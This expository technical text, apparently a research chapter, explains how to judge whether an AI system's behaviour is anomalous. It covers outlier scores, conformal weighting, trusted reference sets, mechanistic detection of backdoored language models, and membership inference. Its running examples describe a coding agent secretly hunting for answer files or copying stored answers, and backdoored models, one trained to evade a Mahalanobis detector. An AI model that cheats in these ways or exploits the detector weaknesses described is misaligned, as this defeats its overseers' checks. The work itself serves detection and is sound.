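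How far from its neighbours a case has to be before it is unusual depends on how spread out they are. The local outlier factor, a widely used method from 2000, identifies cases in sparse neighbourhoods by comparing local densities, as Gao, Tao and colleagues (2026) explain in *SetAD*. Let d(o) be the distance from a point o to its own kth nearest neighbour. For a case p, calculate

reach(p, o) = the larger of d(o) and the distance from p to o

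density(p) = 1 / (mean of reach(p, o) over the k nearest neighbours of p)

LOF(p) = (mean density of those neighbours) / density(p)

Taking the larger distance stops a few very close points from dominating the result. A factor near 1 means the case lies in about as dense a region as its neighbours do. If the case has a mean reach of 6 and each neighbour has a mean reach of 2, the factor is (1/2)/(1/6) = 3. If the neighbours also have a mean reach of 6, the factor is 1.

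The local outlier factor usually uses all variables, so an unusual context can raise it. An analyst can avoid this by choosing neighbours using the contextual variables and calculating densities from the behavioural ones. But whole-number counts can cause problems, because if a dozen neighbours all made 0 outside calls, the distances between them are zero and their density is infinite. For such counts, ranking the case among its neighbours works better.

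### Predicting what is normal from the context

Regression lets the analyst learn from all the comparisons at once. The simplest contextual score is

Z = (y − f(x)) / S

where y is the observed behaviour, f(x) is the prediction from the context and S is the typical size of the prediction errors. A single S ignores the fact that behaviour varies more in some contexts than in others. Suppose two cases are each 4 calls above their predictions and S is 2, so both have a Z of 2. If the standard deviation is really 1 in the first context and 4 in the second, the correct values are 4 and 1.

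Bindini and colleagues predict the spread as well as the mean. On the yacht dataset, their method reached an AUROC of 0.97, against 0.82 for the plain Z-score. Most of the gain seems to come from a more flexible prediction of the mean, because a version with one spread for all inputs already reached 0.95. On the other four datasets, the plain Z-score was within 0.03 of the full method, so the plain score is a sensible place to start.

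Sometimes a mean and a spread are not enough. If an agent makes either 0 or 8 outside calls on some kind of task, the mean may be 4, a number it almost never produces. Quantile regression handles this by estimating the whole distribution of normal scores in a given context. Li and van Leeuwen do it with a forest of decision trees, each of which sorts the comparisons into small batches called leaves. For a context u, the estimated share of normal scores at or below v is

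F(v | u) = Σ wᵢ(u) × 1[scoreᵢ ≤ v]

The last term is 1 if comparison i scores at most v and 0 otherwise. In a single tree, a comparison that shares the case's leaf has a weight of 1 divided by the number of comparisons in the leaf, and any other comparison has a weight of 0. The weight wᵢ(u) is the average of comparison i's weights over all trees. 1 − F(8 | u) estimates how often the coding agent makes 9 or more outside calls on tasks like this one. Li and van Leeuwen base their anomaly score on the gap between the percentiles just below and just above the observed value, since the gap is wide where normal values are rare.

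These predictions are all unreliable in a context with few comparisons. Bindini and colleagues' method therefore gives an interval for the score, which is wider in such contexts. Excluding the 5% of cases with the widest intervals raised the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.92 on the concrete data. An analyst can likewise decline to give a verdict when no similar cases are available.

### Weighting the comparisons

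Comparisons can be of the right kinds but in the wrong proportions. Suppose the analyst collected the 999 tasks in spring, when 3.9% needed software installed, and now monitors an autumn workload in which 39% do. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each comparison by how much more common its kind of input has become. An installation task gets a weight of 0.39/0.039 = 10, and any other task gets 0.61/0.961, or about 0.63. Applied to ranks, their method gives

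p = (w + total weight of comparisons scoring at least as high) / (w + total weight of all comparisons)

where w is the weight of the case. For the 9 calls, this is (10 + 5 × 10 + 0.63)/(10 + 999), or about 0.06.

The 0.06 describes the autumn workload as a whole. An analyst who knows that the case is an installation task should still prefer the 0.15, because weighting controls the false-positive rate over the whole mix, not for each kind of task. The method also assumes that only the mix has changed. Weighting the spring runs can't correct for an update that made the agent behave differently on installation tasks, or for a kind of task that never occurred in spring. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) extends the approach to label shift, where the mix of outcomes changes instead of the mix of inputs.

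Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aerofoils, using 5,000 random splits of the data. Ordinary intervals should have missed 10% of new measurements, but they missed 17.8% when the researchers changed the mix of those measurements. With the correct weights, the intervals missed 9.2%.

The analyst rarely knows the weights. Tibshirani and colleagues estimate them by training a classifier to tell the new inputs from the old ones. An input's weight is proportional to q/(1 − q), where q is the classifier's probability that the input is new. This reduced the misses to 9.0%, and it requires only the inputs, not the behaviour. One type of classifier sometimes gave a probability of 1, which made the weight infinite, so they kept its probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99.

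Unequal weights reduce the effective number of comparisons, which is commonly estimated by the rule of thumb (Σw)²/Σw². For the spring tasks, this gives about 233 instead of 999. Some guarantees depend on the largest weight and are far more conservative. In an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), one group has a weight of about 21 and everything else about 0.99, so these guarantees are only as strong as they would be with a reference set 21 times smaller.

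### Errors in assigning groups

With a thousand tasks, the analyst will probably ask a language model to sort them. Suppose this grader is right about 90% of the tasks that need software installed and 90% of those that don't. It will put about 35 of the 39 installation tasks in the installation group, along with about 96 of the other 960. Nearly three-quarters of the tasks in that group will then need no installation. The share scoring 9 or more falls from 12.8% to about 3.5%, which makes the 9 calls look far more suspicious than they should.

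The grader's overall accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, which is worse for rarer groups. The analyst should instead count how many of the tasks the grader put in the group belong there. Here that means reading about 131 task descriptions, which one person can do in an afternoon. If the case being judged is hard to place, the analyst can calculate its rank p-value in each plausible group and report the largest. This controls the false-positive rate as long as one of the groups is the right one, but it makes real anomalies easier to miss.

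### Matching on the model's own behaviour

Suppose the run with 9 outside calls contained more than 200 tool calls in total, as did 10 of the 999 comparisons, including all six high-scoring ones. We might compare it only with those 10 runs, since longer runs have more chances to leave the directory. The rank p-value would then rise to 7/11, or 0.64. If searching outside the directory is what made these runs long, matching on length would hide the anomaly, a problem epidemiologists call overmatching.

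Labels can cause the same mistake in a way that is harder to notice. "The task needs software installed" describes the task, while "the agent installed software" describes the run. If a hidden trigger makes the agent install a package it does not need, an analyst who matches on the second label will compare that run only with other runs that installed something, and it may look normal. A grader that reads the whole transcript can easily confuse the two kinds of label, so it should see only the task description.

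The safest rule is to match only on conditions that existed before the model acted, such as the task description, the project's files, the available tools and the model version, because the model's behaviour cannot have caused them. For the same reason, an analyst can also match on a network failure halfway through a run if the model didn't cause it. But an agent that keeps notes between sessions may start a task with files that its own earlier misbehaviour produced, and matching on those files could hide a problem that began several sessions ago.

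A condition that existed before the behaviour is still a bad choice for matching if it is the suspected cause. An analyst who suspects that a phrase in the task description caused the behaviour needs some comparison cases without that phrase.

Some questions require comparing cases that behave alike in some respect. The engineer looking for a broken valve has to compare systems with the same heat use, even though heat use is part of a system's behaviour. The study of faulty sensors also matched on readings taken at the same time as the fault, which works only while the fault has not spread to those sensors. In such cases the analyst should check separately whether the matched behaviour is itself anomalous. For example, an analyst who asks whether 9 outside calls are too many for a run of 200 calls should also ask whether 200 calls are too many for the task.

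## Assembling comparison inputs that can be trusted

Matching finds comparison inputs of the right kind, but the model may have misbehaved on some of them too. This is hard to check when the suspicion is about why the model produced an output, as with the coding agent that copied a correct fix. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to tell such cases apart by comparing the model's internal activity on a new input with its activity on a trusted set. Researchers in this field have had to state their assumptions about comparison inputs, and some have measured what happens when those assumptions fail.

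### Normal by assumption

The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety. Paul Christiano set it out in ARC's 2022 post *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which describes joint work with Mark Xu. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.) His example is a model that predicts what the cameras in a diamond vault will show. The cameras normally show the diamond because it is there, but they would also show it if a thief had tampered with them or left a fake. Christiano assumes a dataset in which the diamond always appears safe because it is safe, then asks whether the model makes each new prediction for the same reason.

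He later weakens the assumption to allow some cases in the dataset to have bad causes, as long as careful preparation keeps their share below a small number ε. A new case is then suspicious if we can leave out the reason behind it and still explain at least 1 − ε of the dataset.

Suppose the diamond appears safe in 1,000 cases: 900 because nobody tried to steal it, 92 because a guard stopped the thief, 5 because someone tampered with the cameras and 3 because the thief dropped it on the way out. If ε is 1%, up to 10 cases can go unexplained. A new case of tampering is then suspicious, while a new case in which a guard stops the thief is not. But a clumsy thief is suspicious too, because that reason is also rare in the dataset. Christiano considers such false alarms manageable. He is more concerned about good behaviour that the dataset lacks. If nobody in it ever tried to steal the diamond,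 a clever new defence could look as suspicious as tampering. A trusted set must therefore cover the normal reasons for a behaviour and exclude the bad ones.

In a post proposing experiments in this area, Erik Jenner and colleagues define the task using a model, a distribution of trusted inputs and a distribution of untrusted inputs. The model's behaviour on the trusted inputs is assumed to be "normal". The untrusted inputs are the ones to be judged, and nobody has labelled them as normal or anomalous.

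Researchers have no agreed definition of an anomalous mechanism. Any two inputs produce different activity somewhere in a model, and without a definition we can't say which differences matter. Jenner and colleagues call finding a definition arguably the biggest part of the problem, and Christiano likewise says that ARC lacks an adequate notion of an explanation. For now, researchers mostly compare detectors by deliberately training a second behaviour into a model, so that they know which cases should count as anomalous. Jenner and colleagues worry that these tests may not represent realistic cases well. In a real case, an analyst can claim only that the model's activity differs from its activity on the trusted set, according to a particular score.

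### Distance from the trusted inputs

Many detectors use activations, the numbers that a network computes at each layer while it processes an input. The analyst runs the model on the trusted inputs and calculates the mean μ of the activations and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each one varies and how they vary together. For a new input with activations x, the Mahalanobis distance is

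d = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

As *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (2017) explains, this measures how far a point lies from the centre of a cloud of data, relative to the cloud's size and shape. Suppose there are only two activations, a and b, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the trusted set, and a correlation of ρ between them. Then

d² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

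If ρ is 0.8, an input with activations (2, 2) has a distance of 2.1, while one with activations (2, −2) has a distance of 6.3. Each activation is two standard deviations from its mean in both cases. The second input is much more unusual because the two activations normally rise and fall together.

A layer of a language model has thousands of activations. With n trusted inputs, the estimated covariance matrix describes variation in at most n − 1 directions, so it can't be inverted if the layer has more than n − 1 activations. Researchers either reduce the number of dimensions first or blend the estimate with a simpler matrix (shrinkage). Other detectors keep the trusted activations and calculate each new input's local outlier factor relative to them.

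### Alice and Bob

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested anomaly detectors on Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained each model to answer questions as well as it could when the prompt contained one of 16 "Alice" names, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 "Bob" names. The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer.

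The trusted set contained only Alice prompts, which used four of the names and questions from the easiest quarter of each dataset. The test set contained Alice and Bob prompts, which used the other twelve names of each kind and questions from the hardest quarter. A good detector should give the Bob prompts higher scores, even though the Alice prompts in the test set also have harder questions and unfamiliar names.

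The table shows the average AUROC across detectors and the best AUROC of any detector fitted only to the trusted set. Hemisphere questions are about where a city lies, NLI questions are about whether one statement follows from another, and SciQ questions are about science. An asterisk marks datasets on which Llama did not learn to treat Alice and Bob differently in the test questions, so there was little to detect.

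| Dataset | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Population | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemisphere | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52* | 0.58* |
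| NLI | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53* | 0.56* |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| SciQ | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42* | 0.57* |

Detection worked well on arithmetic and unevenly elsewhere. The best scores overstate what an analyst could expect, because an analyst without labelled anomalies would not know which detector to choose. Access to the unlabelled test inputs helped, but an analyst with a single case has no such batch. With Mistral, a detector using the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.82 on average across datasets, and one that also checked for unusual variation among the test inputs scored 0.94. With Llama, the averages were 0.74 and 0.79.

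The detectors worked even when Bob was right. With Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.83 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer and 0.79 where they differ. This is the main advantage of looking at internal activity, since checking answers can't distinguish Alice from Bob when they agree.

An earlier version of the test used only the names Alice and Bob. EleutherAI, the research group behind the project, pointed out that a detector could score perfectly on that version just by identifying the name in the prompt. Johnston and colleagues compared it with the later version, which uses more names, using Mistral and the Mahalanobis distance. Adding names often made detection much worse, and didn't improve it on any dataset except modular addition.

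The same thing can happen by accident in any trusted set whose inputs share an irrelevant feature. If all the trusted coding tasks come from one customer, the detector may flag tasks from other customers. If the analyst tests it on normal tasks from that customer and anomalous tasks from elsewhere, the detector will seem to work very well. The trusted set should vary in everything the analyst does not want to detect.

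### What the trusted set explains and what the model explains

Johnston and colleagues' trusted sets had a second, unintended problem. On SciQ, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. Population had the same reversal. On Alice, the correct answer was "true" for all the easy questions that the researchers checked and for none of the questions in the test set. A detector could therefore mistake a normal "false" for an anomaly.

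Detection was poor on SciQ with both models. Several detectors had an AUROC below 0.4 with Llama, meaning they tended to score normal cases higher than anomalous ones. On Population, detection failed with Llama but worked well with Mistral, despite the reversal.

EleutherAI's plots of Mistral's activations on the Population dataset suggest why. In a middle layer, the direction with the most variation separated Alice prompts from Bob prompts, and the direction with the second most separated easy questions from hard ones. Both kinds of prompt were farther from the trusted set when the questions were harder, but the Bob prompts were also shifted in another direction.

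Even then, a high AUROC doesn't mean that we can judge a single hard question against easy ones. Suppose two uncorrelated activations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 on the trusted set, so that 1% of trusted inputs lie more than 3.03 from the centre. Hard questions shift the first activation by 4, and Bob's rule shifts the second by 3. A typical hard question is 4 from the centre if it is normal and 5 if it is anomalous. The detector ranks them correctly, but a threshold of 3.03 flags both. This error doesn't lower the AUROC, which depends only on how the hard cases rank against each other.

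The difference between Mistral and Llama on Population must have another explanation, since the trusted questions were chosen in the same way for both. Johnston and colleagues measured how far apart Alice and Bob prompts lie in a model's activations:

S = (distance between the Alice mean and the Bob mean)² / total variance of the activations

No detector did well where S was below 0.01, and few did badly where it was above 0.1. In a follow-up, EleutherAI found that Llama had less separation than Mistral, so the failure on Population with Llama seems to come mostly from the model, and a better trusted set might not have helped much. On SciQ, however, detectors did badly even where the separation was high. Johnston and colleagues suspect that the reversed answers contributed.

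This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from only two models, and the researchers didn't refit the detectors with hard questions or balanced answers in the trusted set. Refitting them on the same model would have measured the effect of the trusted set directly. An analyst also can't use S to predict whether a detector will work, since calculating S requires known anomalies. EleutherAI looked for a substitute that needs no labels, but the variance of the model's outputs was only weakly related to S (R² = 0.21).

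Llama learned the faulty rule on Population and Sentiment, but most detectors still missed it. EleutherAI concluded that a model can develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods do not reliably detect, and lowered the priority of this work. A low score from such a detector is therefore weak evidence that a case is normal.

### Using changes in the weights

Activations are not the only way to compare a case with a trusted set. Lyons Keenan and colleagues, whose method makes small random changes to a model's weights, calculate their score as follows:

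1. Divide the trusted examples into a sampling set and a reference set.
2. Run the original model on every reference input and every case, and record its outputs.
3. Take many small steps away from the original weights. Each step combines a move that reduces the model's loss on the sampling set, a pull back towards the original weights and some random noise. The loss is a measure of how badly the model predicts an output.
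4. After each step, calculate the altered model's loss on each output recorded in step 2. This gives every input a series of losses.
5. Correlate the case's series with the series of each reference input.
6. Average the correlations. A low average means that the case is unusual, so the anomaly score is the average with its sign reversed.

Suppose a reference input has losses of 1, 2, 3 and 2 over four steps. A case with losses of 2, 4, 5 and 3 has a correlation of 0.95 with it, while a case with losses of 2, 5, 2 and 1 has a correlation of 0. The researchers used 1,000 steps for language models.

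They argue that this works because a backdoor has to leave ordinary performance intact, so it tends to depend on combinations of weights that ordinary outputs hardly use. They checked this on an image classifier with about 12,500 weights. For clean images, 208 directions in the space of weights accounted for 90% of the sensitivity to weight changes, compared with 1,605 for backdoored images. They acknowledge that larger models may behave differently.

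They compared the score with four activation-based detectors on language models with backdoors. All the methods had the same 313 trusted examples and 4,096 further clean ones, so the differences in this table come from the score, not the reference data.

| Backdoor and model | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based detector | Correlation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
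| Fixed tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Biography of a software engineer, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Fixed tag, trained to evade detection, Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The first two rows are for models trained on 4,096 examples, by which point the backdoor was well established. After 1,024 examples, the best activation-based detector reached only 0.83 with Gemma, while the correlation score was already at 0.999.

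The results are impressive, but two features of the tests favoured the method. The model trained to evade detection had learned to evade the Mahalanobis distance, and nobody had trained one to evade the correlation score. Every backdoored response was the same three hostile words, so anyone reading the outputs could have found them. A harder test used a model that judges sums as true or false, with a Bob who adds one to the first digit and so believes that 12 + 14 = 36. The method separated Alice from Bob perfectly, but the trusted and test questions were equally difficult, and this version of the method used the whole batch of test inputs. Johnston and colleagues' best detectors also did perfectly on addition. We therefore don't know whether the correlation score would do better than they did on Population or SciQ.

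It is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per case with Gemma, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector on every case and using their method to check the ones it flags. The slowness matters less to an analyst with only one case, but they still need access to the model's weights.

### How large and how clean the set has to be

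Lyons Keenan and colleagues also varied the size of the trusted set for an image classifier with a backdoor, from 50 to 2,500 images, and found little improvement beyond 250. Even 50 images gave an AUROC of 0.988 with the class-clustered score, which averages the correlations within each class of image and keeps the highest average.

They then contaminated the trusted set with images carrying the same trigger as the anomalous cases. At 1%, 2% and 5% contamination, the AUROC of the class-clustered version fell from 0.997 to 0.988, 0.968 and 0.878. The plain average started lower, at 0.984, but fell only to 0.931 at 5%. The class-clustered version is probably more fragile because a single class with enough triggered images can make a backdoored case look normal. An analyst who doubts the trusted set may therefore prefer the plain average, even though it does slightly worse on clean data.

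Contamination with images containing a different trigger made no difference. The class-clustered version still had an AUROC of 0.997 at 5% contamination. Those images would have mattered only to an analyst looking for the other trigger.

All these tests used one dataset of small pictures in ten classes, one type of backdoor and one rate of poisoning in the model's training data. Normal behaviour in a language model is much more varied, so 250 examples may not be enough. The language-model experiments used only one size of trusted set and did not test contaminated sets.

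Contamination also limits how low rank p-values tend to go, however good the score is. Suppose 50 of 1,000 comparisons are anomalies of the same kind as the case, and the score puts all of them above every normal comparison. If the case is typical of its kind, about 25 of them will score at least as high, giving it a rank p-value of about 26/1,001, or 0.026. An analyst who flags only cases with a p-value of 0.01 or lower will miss it, because that threshold allows at most 9 of the 1,000 comparisons to score at least as high as the case.

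### Masking and swamping

Outliers more easily distort scores based on a mean and a standard deviation. *Detection and treatment of outliers for multivariate robust loss reserving* (2022) calls this distortion masking when it hides the outliers and swamping when it makes regular observations look like outliers.

Suppose the coding agent made 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 20 and 22 outside calls on ten comparison tasks, and that it was secretly searching for answer files on the last two. Without those two, the mean is 2.75 and the standard deviation is 1.04, so our case with 9 calls is 6 standard deviations above the mean. With them, the mean is 6.4 and the standard deviation is 7.8, so our case is only 0.3 standard deviations above. The run with 22 calls is only 2 standard deviations above the mean, so a rule that flags anything more than 3 standard deviations out would miss it too.

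The Mahalanobis distance has the same weakness, because it uses a mean and a covariance matrix. *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* gives an example with two measurements on a set of wines. No wine has an exceptionally large ordinary Mahalanobis distance, but distances based on estimates that resist outliers reveal eight outlying wines.

Swamping is easiest to see when the analyst predicts the behaviour from its context. *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* (2026) explains that contaminated cases pull the fitted relationship towards themselves. Suppose five trusted tasks require 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 packages, and the agent makes one outside call per package. A sixth task requires 10 packages, but the agent makes no outside calls because it has found a stored answer and installs nothing. An ordinary regression on all six points predicts 2.4 calls for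 the task with five packages and 1.6 for the one with ten. The normal run with 5 calls is therefore 2.6 away from its prediction and the dishonest run only 1.6, so the normal run looks more suspicious.

### Medians and other robust estimates

The usual remedy is to replace the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with the median distance from the median:

robust score = |x − median| / (1.48 × median of |xᵢ − median|)

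Here x is the case and the xᵢ are the comparisons. The factor 1.48 makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the data are normally distributed. For the ten tasks above, the median is 3 and the median distance from it is 1. The 9 calls now score 4.1 and the 22 calls score 12.8, so both stand out even though the two bad runs are still in the set. In the regression example, we could calculate the slope between every pair of tasks and take the median, which is 1. The dishonest run then differs from its predicted value by 10 calls, and the other runs match theirs exactly.

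Statisticians compare estimators by their breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that must be contaminated before the estimate can be arbitrarily wrong. A single extreme value can move the mean any distance, so its breakdown point approaches zero as the sample grows. The median's breakdown point is one half, so with ten comparisons, four bad values cannot move the median outside the range of the good ones, but five can.

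A common robust method for the Mahalanobis distance is the minimum covariance determinant. It estimates the centre and spread using only the subset of at least about half the observations whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, which is roughly the most compact subset. This subset must contain more observations than there are dimensions, so with a language model's activations the analyst would have to reduce the dimensions first or use a regularised version.

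Robust estimates fail when more than half the comparisons made 0 outside calls, because the median distance from the median is then also 0 and a single call gets an infinite score. Robust estimates also work only if most of the set is normal and the anomalies lie away from the bulk of it, so they won't detect Bob prompts whose activations are mixed in with Alice's.

Cleaning a trusted set by deleting the highest-scoring inputs causes false alarms. Suppose all 1,000 comparison inputs are normal and the analyst deletes the top 50. About 5% of new normal inputs will then score above every remaining one and get a rank p-value of 1/951, or about 0.001. The analyst should use high scores to decide which inputs to inspect, and remove an input only if the inspection finds independent evidence that the model misbehaved on it.

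### Where trust can come from

Lyons Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs examples whose mechanisms can be trusted as well as their outputs. Certifying such a set by its outputs alone is circular, because the analyst is looking for bad mechanisms behind acceptable outputs, and those cases would pass the check.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, 100 of them by Bob's rule, which gives the right answer half the time. If the other 900 answers are all correct and the analyst keeps only correct answers, 50 of the 950 answers in the trusted set will come from Bob's rule. That is a contamination rate of 5.3%, about the level at which the class-clustered score had fallen to 0.878. Checking the answers more strictly would not help, because all 950 are correct.

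One alternative is to inspect how the model produced each output. For the coding agent, this means reading its commands as well as the submitted fix, and checking which files it opened. A full log can show whether the agent opened a file of answers during the run, but not whether it had memorised the answer in training. Simple tasks are also easier to inspect, so a set built this way may contain only simple tasks. Johnston and colleagues deliberately imitate this situation by using easy trusted questions. The analyst should therefore inspect at least some normal cases as difficult as the one being judged, and check whether the detector flags them.

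The analyst can also make the suspected behaviour impossible in the comparison runs. For example, if the agent may be copying answers from a file, the analyst can run the comparison tasks in an environment without that file. The analyst then knows, without checking the outputs, that the agent didn't copy from the file, but it may still have cheated in other ways. The environments should otherwise be as similar as possible, or the detector may respond to some other difference.

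If an analyst suspects a backdoor, they can write new prompts that are unlikely to contain the trigger. This works when the trigger is an odd tag that nobody would type by accident, but less well when it is something like a biography of a software engineer, because an ordinary collection of biographies will include some. The analyst can find and remove these by checking the model's responses if the backdoor produces an insult, but not if it produces something that looks normal. An analyst who can't rule out contamination can build several trusted sets from different sources and score the case against each. Contamination in one set need not affect the others, so if the verdicts differ, the analyst has a reason to inspect the sets before trusting any of them.

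## Choosing comparison models

To test whether something in training caused a behaviour, an analyst needs to keep the input fixed and change the model, whereas a trusted set keeps the model fixed and varies the input. Suppose the coding agent's developer suspects that 500 training tasks, which kept their tools in a shared folder, caused the agent's outside calls. The ideal comparison is a counterfactual model trained without those tasks. If the original agent makes 9 or more outside calls in 11 of 19 reruns and the counterfactual agent does so in 1 of 19, the tasks are a likely cause. A comparison with another company's agent could not support that conclusion, because the two agents differ in many other ways.

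Hardly anyone has an exact counterfactual. Retraining a large model is expensive, and outsiders rarely know what data it learned from. Removing 500 tasks also shortens the training unless other data replace them, and then the comparison includes the effect of the replacement. Two training runs on the same data also usually produce slightly different models, because the data arrive in a different random order or the hardware rounds numbers differently. A careful developer would therefore train several agents with the tasks and several without.

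Membership inference, the task of determining whether a particular document was in a model's training data, is a good test of how much these shortcomings matter. If the model assigns the document an unusually high probability, training on it may be the reason. Researchers can plant documents in the training data, so they know the right answer for every case.

### The likelihood-ratio method

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. The average logarithm of these probabilities measures how likely the text is under the model. This average is a poor score by itself, since any model gives a nursery rhyme a higher average than a page of chemistry, whether or not it trained on either.

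The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2022, corrects for this by comparing models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, describe the approach and apply it to language models. In its full form it works as follows:

1. Measure how likely the target model finds the text.
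2. Train many reference models in the same way as the target, each on a random half of a large pool of examples that includes the text. About half of these models will have trained on it.
3. Measure how likely each reference model finds the text.
4. Fit one normal distribution to the results from models that trained on the text and another to the results from models that did not.
5. Divide the density of the first distribution at the target's value by the density of the second. A high ratio is evidence that the target trained on the text.

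Here is an invented example with two texts, in which all the distributions have a standard deviation of 0.05.

| Average log-probability | Chemistry page | Nursery rhyme |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | −2.42 | −1.01 |
| Reference models that trained on the text, mean | −2.44 | −0.94 |
| Reference models that did not, mean | −2.50 | −1.00 |
| Likelihood ratio | 3.3 | 0.4 |

The target assigns a much higher probability to the rhyme than to the chemistry page. But models that weren't trained on the rhyme assign it just as high a probability, so the ratio is evidence against the target having trained on it. For the chemistry page, the target's value is 3.3 times as probable if the target trained on the page as if it didn't.

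Training reference models on the suspect text is often impractical, so LiRA has a cheaper version that uses only models trained without it. The analyst then asks how far the target lies above them. The chemistry page is (−2.42 + 2.50)/0.05 = 1.6 standard deviations above, and the rhyme is 0.2 below. With only one reference model, we can't estimate a separate standard deviation for each text. If we assume that it is the same for all of them, the ranking depends only on

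reference ratio = average log-probability under the target − average log-probability under the reference

The name comes from the fact that a difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio.

### Inserting documents by coin flip

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative test of how good the reference has to be. The test used OLMo 2 1B, an open one-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2). AI2 trained it on 4 trillion tokens and then on another 50 billion in a stage called mid-training. AI2 also released the model from before mid-training, the data and the order in which the data were used, so outsiders could repeat the stage almost exactly.

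The researchers collected 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and StackExchange posts. The two documents in a pair came from the same kind of source, had similar lengths and were about equally difficult for the model before mid-training. The researchers flipped a coin to choose which one to add to the training data and held out the other. They then repeated AI2's mid-training run, replacing 0.197% of the data chunks with the chosen documents and leaving everything else in its place. They used AI2's released run as the counterfactual.

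Many earlier studies took documents published before a model's training cutoff as members and later ones as non-members, so a detector could succeed by recognising newer writing. The coin flip prevents this. The researchers also searched the earlier training data for passages of 40 or more words shared with supposedly new documents, and replaced 156 documents that failed this check. Their main results use the 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document was new to the model and appeared once.

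The researchers compared four situations. In the first, an outsider has no reference model. In the second, the outsider has the published checkpoint from before mid-training. In the third, the outsider trains a reference by following the published recipe with a different random order. To test this, the researchers used another of AI2's runs, which had the same data as the counterfactual. In the fourth, the reference is the exact counterfactual, which is available only in the experiment.

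| Reference | AUROC | True-positive rate at 1% false positives | The same, with a threshold per domain | Pairs needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (average log-probability) | 0.519 | 1.4% | – | – |
| Published checkpoint | 0.603 | 1.3% | 2.8% | 87 |
| Retrained model | 0.745 | 3.7% | 8.2% | 14 |
| Exact counterfactual | 0.767 | 3.8% | 16.5% | 13 |

The best score tested without a reference reached 0.566. This score subtracts the log-probability that the model expects at each position. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught only 1.6% of inserted documents, compared with 1% for guessing.

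Even comparison with the exact counterfactual doesn't show whether most single documents were trained on. Training on a document once raised its average log-probability by 0.0221 relative to its partner, which makes each token about 2% more probable. This effect is smaller than its variation between documents, which has a standard deviation of 0.0309. The inserted document still gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs. That figure is higher than the AUROC because the documents in each pair have the same type and difficulty, while the AUROC compares any inserted document with any held-out one.

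The last column of the table concerns a different question, whether the model trained on a collection of documents. Power is the chance that a test detects a real effect. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of pairs is roughly

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) / d)²

where d is the mean difference within pairs divided by its standard deviation. With the exact counterfactual d is about 0.71, so n is about 12.3 and the analyst needs 13 pairs. With the published checkpoint d falls to about 0.27, which is why the test needs so many more. These numbers assume that the analyst has a matched document known to be outside the training data for every suspect one.

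A single document is easier to detect when it is repeated. For arXiv papers inserted 1, 2, 4 and 8 times, the true-positive rate at 1% false positives was 6%, 14%, 41% and 79%. Each level from 2 copies upward had only about 100 pairs, so one or two held-out papers set the threshold. This makes the exact percentages unreliable, but the rise is too steep to be explained by where the threshold fell.

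### How close the reference has to be

Banaei and colleagues conclude that a retrained reference is almost as good as the exact counterfactual. It recovers 92% of the counterfactual's advantage over chance ((0.745 − 0.5)/(0.767 − 0.5)), while the published checkpoint recovers 39%. For a collection, the analyst needs one extra pair to use the retrained model.

Changing the random order of the training data makes little difference. On documents that neither run had trained on, the average log-probabilities from two of AI2's runs differed with a standard deviation of only 0.0075. This noise affects both documents in a pair, so it accounts for 2 × 0.0075² / 0.0309², or about 12%, of the variance in the differences between partners.

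The comparison with the retrained model has two weaknesses. First, AI2's second run used exactly the same data, whereas an outsider would have to reconstruct the data from a description and would probably get some of it wrong. Second, the two references differ much more when the thresholds are set by domain, with the counterfactual catching 16.5% of inserted documents and the retrained model 8.2%. An analyst judging a single document at a low false-positive rate should therefore expect to lose more by using the retrained model than the AUROC implies.

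The published checkpoint is a poor comparison model because it has had no mid-training. A document may be more likely under the target than under the checkpoint because the target trained on that document, or because it learned from 50 billion tokens of other text, much of it perhaps on related subjects. Comparing the two models doesn't show which explanation is correct.

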